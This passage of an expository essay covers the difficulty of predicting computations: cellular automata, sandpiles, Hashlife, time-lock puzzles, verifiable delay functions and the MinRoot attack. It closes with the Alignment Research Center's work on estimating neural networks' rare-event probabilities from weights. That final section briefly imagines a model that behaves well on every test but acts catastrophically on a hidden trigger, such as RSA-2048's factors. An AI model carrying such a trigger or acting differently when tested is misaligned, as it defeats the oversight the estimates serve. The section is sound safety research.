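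Predicting Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it easily. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer can solve in a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length, with a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of that length. With one processor per cell, an ordinary simulation of a million rows takes a million rounds, while a method in NC might take a few hundred or a few thousand.

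If anyone found such a method for Rule 110, every problem in P would have one, and P would equal NC. Neary and Woods (2011) note in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that most researchers believe the two classes differ. The question still appears to be open. None of the autumn 2026 results described earlier settles it. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (April 2026) still uses P-completeness to separate hard prediction problems from easier ones.

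Even if P and NC differ, a parallel computer might predict Rule 110 much faster than by computing each row in turn. P-completeness doesn't rule out a method that predicts t rows ahead in √t rounds, which would take only 1,000 rounds for a million rows. P-completeness also concerns only the worst case.

The time hierarchy theorem limits prediction without relying on any conjecture, but the limit is weak. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to prove that no method can speed up a universal Turing machine on all inputs by more than about the square of a logarithm. Rule 110 takes about t² log t rows to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, so the same reasoning shows only that, roughly, no method can always predict n rows in much fewer than √n steps. For a million rows, that is about 1,000 steps, while ordinary simulation takes about a trillion cell updates to compute a single cell. Nobody has proved how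 much of that gap a better method could close.

Theyssier also shows that a cellular automaton's long-run behavior can be undecidable even when its short-term behavior is easy to predict, and vice versa. In a "freezing" automaton, a cell can change only in one direction, for instance from white to grey to black. A parallel computer can quickly predict any one-dimensional automaton of this kind, yet for some of them it is undecidable whether a given cell will ever reach a given state. For the opposite case, Theyssier uses an automaton that computes inside closed zones, each of which loses a cell whenever a moving marker bounces off its edge. Predicting this automaton for t rows is P-complete, but its long-run behavior is easy to determine because every finite zone eventually runs out of cells.

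### Sandpiles in one, two and three dimensions

The same rule can be easy or hard to predict depending on the number of dimensions. Moore and Nilsson showed this in 1999, in *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles*, for a model that physicists use to study avalanches. Each site on a grid holds some grains of sand. A site with at least as many grains as it has neighbours topples, giving one grain to each neighbour, which can make the neighbours topple too. The avalanche ends when no site has enough grains to topple, and the final arrangement doesn't depend on the order in which the sites topple.

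In one dimension, a site topples when it has two grains. Take the row 0111121110, with a 2 at position 6 and zeros at positions 1 and 10. The avalanche fills both zeros and leaves a new one between them. Every toppling sends one grain left and one right, so the centre of mass can't move, and the new zero must be at 1 + 10 − 6 = 5. Simulating the avalanche takes 20 topplings. If the zeros are at positions 0 and 1,000,000 and the extra grain is at 400,000, the same calculation gives 600,000 for the new zero, but a simulation takes 240 billion topplings. When a row has many 2s, Moore and Nilsson handle them one at a time, which takes about n log n steps for n sites. They also give a parallel method that takes about (log n)³ rounds.

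In three dimensions, predicting the final arrangement is P-complete, because sand can be arranged into logic circuits. A site topples when it has six grains, so a line of sites with five grains works like a fuse, with each toppling setting off the next. Where three fuses meet, a central site with five grains is an OR gate, because a signal on either incoming fuse topples it. With four grains it is an AND gate, because it needs both signals. These gates can't reverse a signal, but any circuit can be rearranged so that NOT gates appear only at its inputs, where the builder can reverse the input instead.

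The fuses have to cross without touching, which is easy in three dimensions and apparently impossible in two. Fast parallel methods exist for circuits that have no crossings and no NOT gates, so the proof doesn't work for a flat sandpile. Nobody had found a fast parallel method for the flat sandpile either, and *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* (Formenti and Perrot, 2019) still listed the two-dimensional case as open twenty years after Moore and Nilsson posed it. In some other automata, two dimensions are enough to make prediction hard. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* describes a freezing rule that is easy to predict along a line, but predicting it is P-complete when the rule is extended to a flat grid.

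### Hashlife

In 1984 Gosper published a method for running Life, now called Hashlife, that can skip enormous numbers of generations. It relies on the fact that nothing in Life spreads faster than one cell per generation. If we know a 4-by-4 square, we can therefore work out its central 2-by-2 square one generation later, whatever surrounds it. For an 8-by-8 square, the method works as follows:

1. Divide it into nine overlapping 4-by-4 squares, each two cells from the next.
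2. Find the centre of each one generation later. The nine centres fit together into a 6-by-6 square.
3. Divide that into four overlapping 4-by-4 squares and find their centres after another generation. These form the central 4-by-4 square of the original, two generations on.
4. Store this result with the 8-by-8 square, and look it up whenever the same square appears again, at any place or time.

The program handles a 16-by-16 square in the same way, using nine and then four 8-by-8 squares, to get its central 8-by-8 square four generations later. Each further doubling of the side doubles the number of generations. The program stores each distinct square only once and builds larger squares from references to smaller ones, so an empty square with a side of 2^100 cells takes about 100 entries.

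Hashlife is much faster than an ordinary simulation for long runs of Gosper's gun. The gun's stream of gliders is so regular that the number of different squares of each size stays below a fixed limit, however long the gun runs. Each doubling of the number of generations therefore adds about the same amount of work. Hashlife needs only about a hundred doublings to reach generation 2^100, when the gun has fired about 4 × 10^28 gliders. An ordinary simulation running at a billion generations a second would take 40 trillion years.

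Hashlife gains almost nothing on a random grid. There are only 65,536 possible 4-by-4 squares, so the program soon has the results for all of them stored, but there are 18 billion billion possible 8-by-8 squares, and a random grid of a trillion cells contains hardly any of them twice. The program computes nearly every larger square from scratch, fills its memory with results it never reuses, and can be slower than an ordinary simulation. Random grids in Life usually settle into small static or blinking objects after some thousands of generations, and Hashlife then becomes useful. A version for one-dimensional automata would presumably have the same trouble with the random-looking part of Rule 30.

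Hashlife falls between these extremes when it runs a Turing machine built in Life. The machine's guns and wiring repeat the same motions thousands of times, so Hashlife can skip most of that work. But it can't skip the machine's calculation unless that also repeats.

### Coarse-graining

Hashlife gives the exact state of every cell. Another approach is to give up some of the detail in exchange for a simpler rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, extended a short report from 2004 into a systematic search for such simplifications in 2006. They divide a row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with one coarse cell. If P is this replacement, f the original rule and g a proposed coarse rule, they require that, for every starting row a,

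P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).

The left side is the result of running the original rule for N rows and then simplifying. The right side is the result of simplifying first and then running the coarse rule once. The two must be equal, so the coarse rule gives the correct coarse cells however long it runs.

In Rule 146, for example, a new cell is black if the three cells above it are all black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and colour a coarse cell black only if all three are black. Rule 146 produces three adjacent black cells only from five in the row above, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore all black three rows later exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are all black now, so the coarse cells follow the very simple Rule 128.

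We can find out whether a given block will be all black after 3 million rows by checking whether it and the million blocks on each side are all black at the start. That means looking at about 6 million cells instead of making about 9 trillion updates. However, seven of the eight possible blocks become white in the coarse pattern, so we can no longer tell them apart. Swapping one of these seven for another at the start can change the detailed pattern over an ever wider area, but it doesn't change the coarse pattern.

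Sometimes the coarse description keeps most of what people want to know. Rule 184 is a simple traffic model in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. The coarse rule for blocks of two cells distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but loses the positions of individual cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They suspect that these rules have coarse versions too, but with larger blocks than their computers could search.

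The figure of 240 sounds more impressive than it is, because some of the coarse versions hardly help. For Rule 110, one version reduces the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 63 and remains about as complicated as the original. Another uses the fact that Rule 110 can never produce the sequence white, black, white, black, white. If a coarse cell is black only for that sequence, every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onwards. This is a correct but useless prediction about a universal system. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton with 14 states gives a better example, at least if the entries they left open are filled in suitably. The cells in its coarse version never change, and they show where three kinds of lasting structure are.

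Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that undecidability and irreducibility are poor measures of physical complexity, since the large-scale features physicists care about may still be predictable. That seems right, but they use the two terms interchangeably. Theyssier's freezing automata show that a system can have one property without the other.

### Easy and hard starting states

Rule 110 is universal, but some starting rows make its later rows easy to predict. If it starts from its repeating background, row 1,000,000 is the same as row 1, because the background returns every seven rows and 999,999 is a multiple of seven. Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026), in *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*, give another easy case, a ring of five cells. From 00001, Rule 110 produces 00011, 00111, 01101, 11111 and 00000, and then nothing changes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*,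 a 2025 paper on machine learning, is therefore wrong to infer from Rule 110's universality that finding a cell in row N "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts".

Universality guarantees that some starting states are hard, because no single method can predict all of them dramatically faster than the machines they encode. But predicting these states can still be much faster than running Rule 110 itself. If a starting row encodes a Turing machine that runs for a million steps, Rule 110 takes about 20 trillion rows to imitate it, while anyone who recognises the encoding can run the Turing machine directly.

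Cook's proof has almost no bearing on typical starting rows, because the gliders in an encoded machine have to be precisely spaced along the whole row, which won't happen by chance. A random row might still be hard to predict, as Rule 30 seems to be from a single black cell, but showing this would require a different argument.

Coarse questions can be hard too. Someone could build a Life pattern that carries out a long calculation and then switches on a gun only if the answer is yes. Whether the number of live cells eventually grows without limit is a very coarse question, but answering it for this pattern is as hard as doing the calculation. If the calculation might never end, no general method can answer the question for every such pattern. Most patterns don't contain such a computer, however, and with a lone gun the number of live cells obviously grows without limit.

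## Repeated squaring, a calculation designed to have no shortcut

Unlike Rule 30 and Rule 110, some calculations are designed to be hard to predict. Cryptographers sometimes need one that takes a set time however many computers work on it. A common choice is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number n. Anyone who knows the prime factors of n can skip almost all of the squarings. Nobody knows how to skip them without the factors, but nobody has proved it impossible.

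### A lock that takes time to open

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen period had passed. A bidder could use it to seal an auction bid, or a diarist to keep a diary private for fifty years. Decrypting the message has to take work that can't be divided among computers. A key short enough for one computer to find by trial and error in about the right time doesn't meet this requirement, because a thousand computers would find it a thousand times faster. A lucky guess could also find it on the first day.

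In the time-lock puzzle, the maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and publishes n, a starting number and a number of squarings, t. The solver squares the starting number, keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that remainder, and so on for t squarings. The maker also publishes the encrypted message's key with the final remainder added to it, so a solver who reaches that remainder can subtract it to get the key and read the message.

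Take p = 11 and q = 23, so that n = 253, and square 2 ten times:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

(The third squaring gives 256, which leaves 3.) These ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024.

The maker can use an eighteenth-century theorem by Leonhard Euler. If a number shares no factor with n, the remainders of its powers repeat whenever the exponent grows by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 10 × 22 = 220 here. The maker can therefore replace the exponent 1,024 with 144, its remainder after division by 220. Since 144 = 128 + 16, and the list above gives 36 for 2^128 and 9 for 2^16, the maker multiplies 36 by 9 to get 324, then divides by n to get the final remainder, 71.

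For ten squarings, this saves almost no work. For a million, the maker needs about 20 squarings to find that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220, then five squarings and two multiplications to find that 2^56 leaves a remainder of 163 when divided by 253.

An outsider who learned the number 220 could work out the primes, because 253 − 220 + 1 = 34 is their sum and 253 is their product. Finding (p − 1)(q − 1) is therefore as hard as factoring n. Because 253 is easy to factor, real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits. The remainders in the toy example also start repeating after 20 squarings, a flaw that large random primes almost certainly avoid.

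The maker can thus predict a run that, as far as anyone knows, the solver cannot. A fast program with the factors of n built in always exists, but only the maker knows how to find it. A maker who erases the primes after publishing the puzzle loses the shortcut too. Irreducibility, as a property of the calculation alone, therefore describes the solver's problem poorly.

### LCS35

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, and Ron Rivest made a puzzle, LCS35, to keep it shut for another 35 years. The solver starts from 2 and must square it repeatedly, 79,685,186,856,218 times in all, modulo a number n that has 2,048 binary digits. Someone who knows the factors of n can get the same result with a few thousand multiplications.

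In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalls how he chose the number of squarings. He started from an estimate of 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. At that speed the puzzle would take over 840 years, but he assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that.

Two solutions arrived in 2019, about fifteen years early. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished on April 15, and a team called Cryptophage finished on May 10. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives their computing times, from which we can work out their average speeds. Numberworld's *LCS35 Challenge* (2018) lists Fabrot's processor and software.

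| | Hardware | Computing time | Squarings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrot | Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary desktop processor | 3 years 3 months | about 780,000 |
| Cryptophage | FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can configure for one task | 2 months | about 15 million |

Fabrot and Cryptophage both carried out all 80 trillion squarings in order. Rivest's forecast implied that a computer in 2016, when Fabrot started, would do only about 50,000 squarings a second. Better software probably explains part of why Fabrot's computation ran faster than forecast, since Rivest had based his estimate on a Java program, while Fabrot used a library written for fast arithmetic on long numbers. Cryptophage could also speed up each squaring by using a circuit that worked on many parts of the product at once. Rivest and the other two designers had foreseen a little parallel work of this kind in 1996.

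The 35-year forecast was wrong about the speed of machines but right about the number of steps. If anything, LCS35 is mild evidence that there is no shortcut, because people willing to compute for years still did every squaring. It also illustrates a practical weakness of time-lock puzzles. The delay begins only when someone starts the calculation, which must then keep running until the end. Rivest and colleagues had thought the method best for puzzles that take less than a month.

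Rivest has since published a successor puzzle that requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years. At Cryptophage's speed, it would take about 150 years.

### Why people believe there is no shortcut

In 1996, the only evidence was that the puzzle's designers knew of no obvious way to split the work. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) still states the claim as a conjecture, called the Sequential Squaring Assumption.

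Knowing the factors of n gives a shortcut, but there might be another that doesn't need them. In 2020 Rotem and Segev proved, in *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, that for a restricted kind of program, any shortcut could be turned into a fast method for factoring n. Such a program can add, subtract, multiply and divide remainders modulo n, and test whether two are equal, but it can't look at their digits. A shortcut here means finding the result of t squarings from a random start in fewer than t rounds, even with many processors and a long preparation.

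The toy example gives the main idea. One round of arithmetic can at most double the exponent, so getting from x to x^1,024 takes ten rounds. A program that finishes sooner must use a different formula that gives the same remainders, such as x^144, which takes eight. But anyone who notices that these two formulas agree can find the factors of 253:

1. The difference between the exponents is 880, so 2^880 must leave a remainder of 1.
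2. Halving 880 until it is odd gives 55. The remainder of 2^55 is 208, and 208² leaves 1.
3. Therefore 253 divides 208² − 1, which equals 207 × 209. It divides neither number alone, so each must contain one of its primes. Euclid's method finds 23 in the first and 11 in the second.

Real programs can read digits, which sometimes makes a problem much easier. For example, the Jacobi symbol is a value of 1, 0 or −1 that number theorists assign to a pair of numbers. Computing it is as hard as factoring for the restricted programs but easy for ordinary ones. Rotem and Segev acknowledge this, and add that the model is still informative about problems whose answer is a remainder, such as repeated squaring. They also cite a similar result by Jonathan Katz, Julian Loss and Jiayu Xu for programs that may read digits but must give a series of multiplications that produces their answer.

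Both results are good reasons to doubt that an easy trick exists, but they depend on factoring being hard. No one has proved that it is, and a large enough quantum computer could factor n quickly.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so we don't know whether the findings affect repeated squaring. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, which relies on the difficulty of factoring numbers of the same length as the n in LCS35. That suggests, but doesn't establish, that LCS35-sized puzzles are safe for now. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had also seemed safe for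 decades, and a message locked for that long has to withstand any mathematics that people or AI systems discover in the meantime.

### Hash chains

Hash chains have a stronger proof behind them, at least in an idealised form. A hash function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. A hash chain applies the function to a starting string, then to the result, and so on t times. Theorists often replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function that picks a random output for each new input and gives the same output whenever that input is repeated. A chain built from a random oracle provably has no shortcut, even for someone with a vast number of processors, because each step needs the previous output, and a guess at a 256-bit output has a 1 in 2^256 chance of being right. The proof doesn't depend on the difficulty of factoring or any other unproven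 assumption.

However, the maker of the chain has no secret shortcut either. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) cites a theorem by Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan that if a maker uses only the random oracle and queries it q times to build a puzzle, a solver can open the puzzle in about q rounds. The maker can still save time by using more processors. For example, a thousand processors can each compute a short chain at the same time, and the maker can then lock the start of each chain with the end of the one before. The solver has to go through the chains in order, so the maker finishes in about a thousandth of the solver's time, but does just as much work.

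Real hash functions are fixed programs. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* that none behaves exactly like a random oracle. Chains of real hash functions are believed, but not proven, to have no shortcut.

### Checking a result without repeating the run

The solver of a time-lock puzzle knows the result is right because it unlocks a readable message. Without a message, other people might have to repeat the whole calculation to check the result. A verifiable delay function, or VDF, takes a set time to compute, but its result comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly.

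Repeated squaring can be used in lotteries. In Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, 32 participants take turns contributing numbers that help determine who will add later blocks of transactions. The last participant can see the other 31 contributions, try out several numbers and submit the one with the best outcome. If the lottery first puts the contributions through a calculation that takes long enough, the last participant has to choose before learning the outcome.

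In 2019 Benjamin Wesolowski published a short proof for repeated squaring. Suppose a prover has squared x a total of t times and reached y. The proof works as follows:

1. The prover publishes y.
2. The checker picks a large prime number L at random.
3. The prover divides 2^t by L, which gives a quotient Q and a remainder r, and publishes s, the remainder of x^Q modulo n.
4. The checker works out r, which takes only about log t steps, and tests whether s^L × x^r leaves the remainder y.

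The test works because 2^t = Q × L + r. In the toy example, x = 2, t = 10 and y = 71. If L is 7, then 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, so Q = 146 and r = 2. The prover finds that 2^146 leaves a remainder of 31. The checker finds that 31^7 leaves a remainder of 81 and multiplies this by 2² to get 324. That leaves a remainder of 71, which matches y.

A prover who knew L in advance could cheat. With L = 7, anyone can choose s = 5, calculate that 5^7 × 4 leaves a remainder of 45 modulo n, and publish 45 as the result. The prover must therefore commit to y before learning L. Someone who has committed to a wrong y would have to find an Lth root of an essentially arbitrary number modulo n, and nobody knows how to do that quickly without the factors of n. The one harmless exception is n − y, here 182, which also passes if the prover uses n − s, so practical versions treat y and n − y as the same answer.

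For a run as long as LCS35, the checker needs fewer than a thousand multiplications, compared with the prover's 80 trillion squarings. This doesn't help anyone learn y sooner, because the checker can test an answer only when someone supplies both y and s, and there are far too many possible answers to try them all. Predicting the result of a run can therefore take far more computation than checking it afterwards.

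General techniques called SNARKs can also produce short proofs for other programs, including hash chains, though usually with a lot of extra work for the prover. These proofs establish that a program produced a certain output, but someone still has to examine the output to know whether it is harmful.

### MinRoot

Anyone who knows the factors of n can calculate Lth roots and therefore forge Wesolowski's proof. A lottery needs an n whose factors nobody knows. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues write in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that the Ethereum Foundation planned for many people to create such a number jointly, until an audit found an attack on the procedure. The foundation then turned to MinRoot, a VDF from 2021 that has no secret factors.

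MinRoot repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a known prime of about 255 binary digits. (Modulo 23, for example, the fifth root of 17 is 7, because 7^5 = 16,807, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23.) The usual method needs about 254 squarings for each root, but checking a root takes only three multiplications. The designers claimed that even 2^128 processors could not make the whole calculation more than twice as fast.

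Biryukov and colleagues refuted this with an attack that relies on the fifth root of a product being the product of the fifth roots. The attacker prepares a table of roots of small primes. Modulo 23, the root of 2 is 6 and the root of 3 is 18. To find the root of 17, the attacker multiplies 17 by the fifth powers of various numbers until the remainder is a product of 2s and 3s. The fifth power of 5 leaves 20, and 17 × 20 leaves 18, which is 2 × 3 × 3. The root of 18 is therefore 6 × 18 × 18, which leaves 12. Dividing by 5 modulo 23 gives 7, the root of 17. Many processors can try different multipliers at once.

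With about 34 million processors, the attack would find each root an estimated 3.7 times faster, and with about 540 million, an estimated 20 times faster. These estimates ignore the time processors need to communicate, and it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine. The attack also doesn't skip any of MinRoot's rounds, and it takes far more total work than the usual method. But a VDF is supposed to guarantee a minimum computing time however many processors are used, so the attack broke the designers' claim.

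A group of experts found the attack in three days. A company had already developed a chip for MinRoot, and Ethereum and Filecoin, a data-storage network, put their plans on hold. Herold and colleagues noted that a larger prime could in theory stop this attack, but they were more worried that researchers did not know which attacks to look for. MinRoot's designers had assumed that the right way to test it was with methods for attacking hash functions and encryption. Those methods don't test for delay, and people had rarely studied how to use millions of processors to save a few steps, because doing so is so wasteful. The statement recommended against using VDFs in Ethereum for now.

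## Estimating a neural network's average behaviour without running it

People who oversee an AI system more often want an average, such as how likely it is to do something disastrous, than a single result like the solution to a time-lock puzzle. They usually estimate the average by sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, is trying to calculate such averages from a network's weights instead. This is the most direct test so far of whether anyone can predict a neural network other than by running it. In 2026 ARC's researchers beat sampling by a wide margin on small networks with random weights. They can't yet do this for trained networks in general, and variations of sampling still do well on deep networks with random weights.

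### What sampling costs

The average of N random runs typically differs from the true average by about the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √N. If a model gives false answers half the time, 10,000 runs will usually estimate that rate to within one percentage point, and halving that margin takes 40,000 runs. Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. Sampling still takes little compute, because the error doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Ten thousand random runs are as informative about a network with 2^1,000 possible inputs as about one with a million.

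The probabilities of rare events are much harder to estimate by sampling. An event with a probability of one in a million has a 99% chance of never occurring in 10,000 runs, in which case the estimate is zero, the same as for an impossible event. For an event of small probability p, the mean squared error of sampling with N runs is about p/N, while that of always guessing zero is p². Guessing zero is therefore more accurate whenever p is below 1/N. If the event never occurs, the runs still put an upper limit on its probability, about 3/N with 95% confidence.

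The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a post from November 2025, gives an example in which understanding a network would help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that someone knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Seeing even one would take about 10^18 runs, or over 30 years at a billion runs a second. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in all. (That gives only a rough figure for each condition. A hundred million runs would bring the error down to about 10%.)

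This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose that in one of every thousand cases where the first condition holds, a common cause also brings about the other two. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-9, a billion times higher than if the conditions were independent, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal it. Someone would have to find the common cause by examining the network itself.

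### Two attempts from 2024

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models with one, two or four layers. They drew random inputs from precisely specified distributions and asked how often a model would rank a particular token first. They chose tokens with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model.

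Importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the rare token likely, sample them more often than they would occur by chance, and correct the average for this oversampling. Activation extrapolation methods run ordinary inputs, fit a smooth distribution to numbers inside the model, and estimate the rare event's probability from the tail of that distribution. Both types of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

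But importance sampling works only if the search succeeds. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when it encounters the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. No search is likely to find that input, although the model could easily recognise it.

In the same year, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues looked for guarantees instead of estimates. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved a lower bound on the share of inputs each one gets right. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means about 16.8 million runs. A compact proof replaces most of these runs with reasoning about the model's weights.

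Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and more accurate understanding led to stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was small, unexplained irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the irregularities push the result in the wrong direction, and these allowances add up quickly.

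ARC's approach is more optimistic. If nothing suggests a connection between two parts of a calculation, it treats them as independent, so that their irregularities mostly cancel. The resulting estimate can be wrong. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if "x and y" and "y and z" are both true, where x, y and z are random bits. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because both conditions use y. Anyone who points out the shared input can correct the estimate.

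### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate, one worked out from the weights, can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator, a program that receives the network's weights, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. The estimator must meet three requirements:

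- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random runs achieve on average.
- It is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator may take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must derive the average from the network's structure, without relying on untested inputs resembling tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) applies the same rule to the network's parts. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator may not rely on them doing so in general.

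The estimator may run the network, but each run counts only as information about that one input. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator should return 100 divided by 2^20, or about 0.0001. ARC accepts this odd-looking estimate because it believes that if the network outputs 1 on every input, there is a short reason for it, which the explanation should contain. The rule is meant for models that might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere, since a mechanistic estimator never uses good behaviour on tests as evidence about other inputs.

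The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and only the estimator has to be able to use it. ARC doesn't expect people to read it, because it may be as incomprehensible as the network.

The principle as stated has a flaw, because the explanation could contain the average and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixes this by splitting the network's input into a context and the rest. The explanation must be ready before a random context is drawn, and the estimator must then find the average output for that context. If the context has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages, far too many for the explanation to list. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a specially chosen context could contain a difficult program that the explanation doesn't cover, and no estimator could be expected to handle that.

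ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 random runs are enough to reveal the difference. If it is too large to be chance, some gates may share inputs, as in the small circuit above, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation can list the bits that matter, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can treat the others as fifty-fifty, which halves the typical error compared with 512 random runs. Because this gain is modest, ARC promises only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

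Another version of the principle addresses how to find the explanation. A second program builds it during the network's training, adding to it as structure appears, and takes no longer than the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for a realistic network.

### Averages for any program

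ARC also considers the case where the "network" is a universal Turing machine. The weights then encode an arbitrary program that runs for at most a million steps. The principle implies that a single estimator can match sampling for every such program, given the right explanation. ARC notes that solving this case would solve all the others, because a universal machine can imitate any network.

The principle also implies that an estimator can do this for randomly chosen programs without an explanation. Its estimates would have to converge on the right answer for every program, including highly structured ones, as it is given more time, so it would probably have to search for structure systematically. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold".

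This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, by which no method can predict every program much faster than running it, because the principle always allows the estimator at least about as much time as one run takes. If a program ignores its random input, every run gives the same result, and the estimator can run it once. Rule 30 started from a single black cell has no random input, so the principle offers no shortcut for it.

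Finding the average over many different runs can take much less computation than doing the runs, because the average leaves out which start led to which result. For example, Rule 30's centre cell is equally likely to be black or white when the starting row is random. A long hash chain from a random start is about equally likely to end in a 0 or a 1, even in the idealised case where no single chain has a shortcut. The details that make each run unpredictable hardly affect these averages. Coarse-graining also saves computation by leaving out detail.

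Exact averages can still be hard to compute. The permanent of a grid is the average product over all the allowed selections of entries, multiplied by the number of selections. The November 2026 proof about the permanent therefore also shows that computing this average exactly takes a very large number of additions and multiplications. Approximations are easier. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random permanents, among other problems. Its method repeatedly carries out one piece of the calculation exactly, then replaces the result with a simpler approximation so that the description doesn't grow exponentially.

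### Passing a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive or 0 otherwise. The width, n, is the number of neurons in a layer. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a normal distribution (bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over these inputs.

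Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. One neuron's total is 3x + 4y and another's is 4x − 3y, and each neuron outputs its total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both totals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². A standard formula then gives each neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. An estimate from 10,000 sampled runs would typically be off by about 0.03.

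The next layer's average is harder to estimate, because the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a normal distribution. Suppose a third neuron subtracts the second output from the first. Its total has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.13. If we treat the total as normal, the same formula gives an average output of 1.65, but the correct value is 1.41.

We can improve the estimate by also tracking the distribution's shape, using numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution and measure departures from it, such as lopsidedness or heavy tails. In this example, a correction based on the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 1.56. Wide networks are easier to estimate because each neuron adds up hundreds of contributions, so its total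 is usually much closer to a normal distribution.

Cumulant propagation begins with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer. An exact formula gives the effect of multiplying by the weights. The step that turns negative totals into 0 has no such simple formula, so the method approximates it with a polynomial and calculates the new cumulants from that. After the last layer, the method gives the means of the outputs without having run the network on any input.

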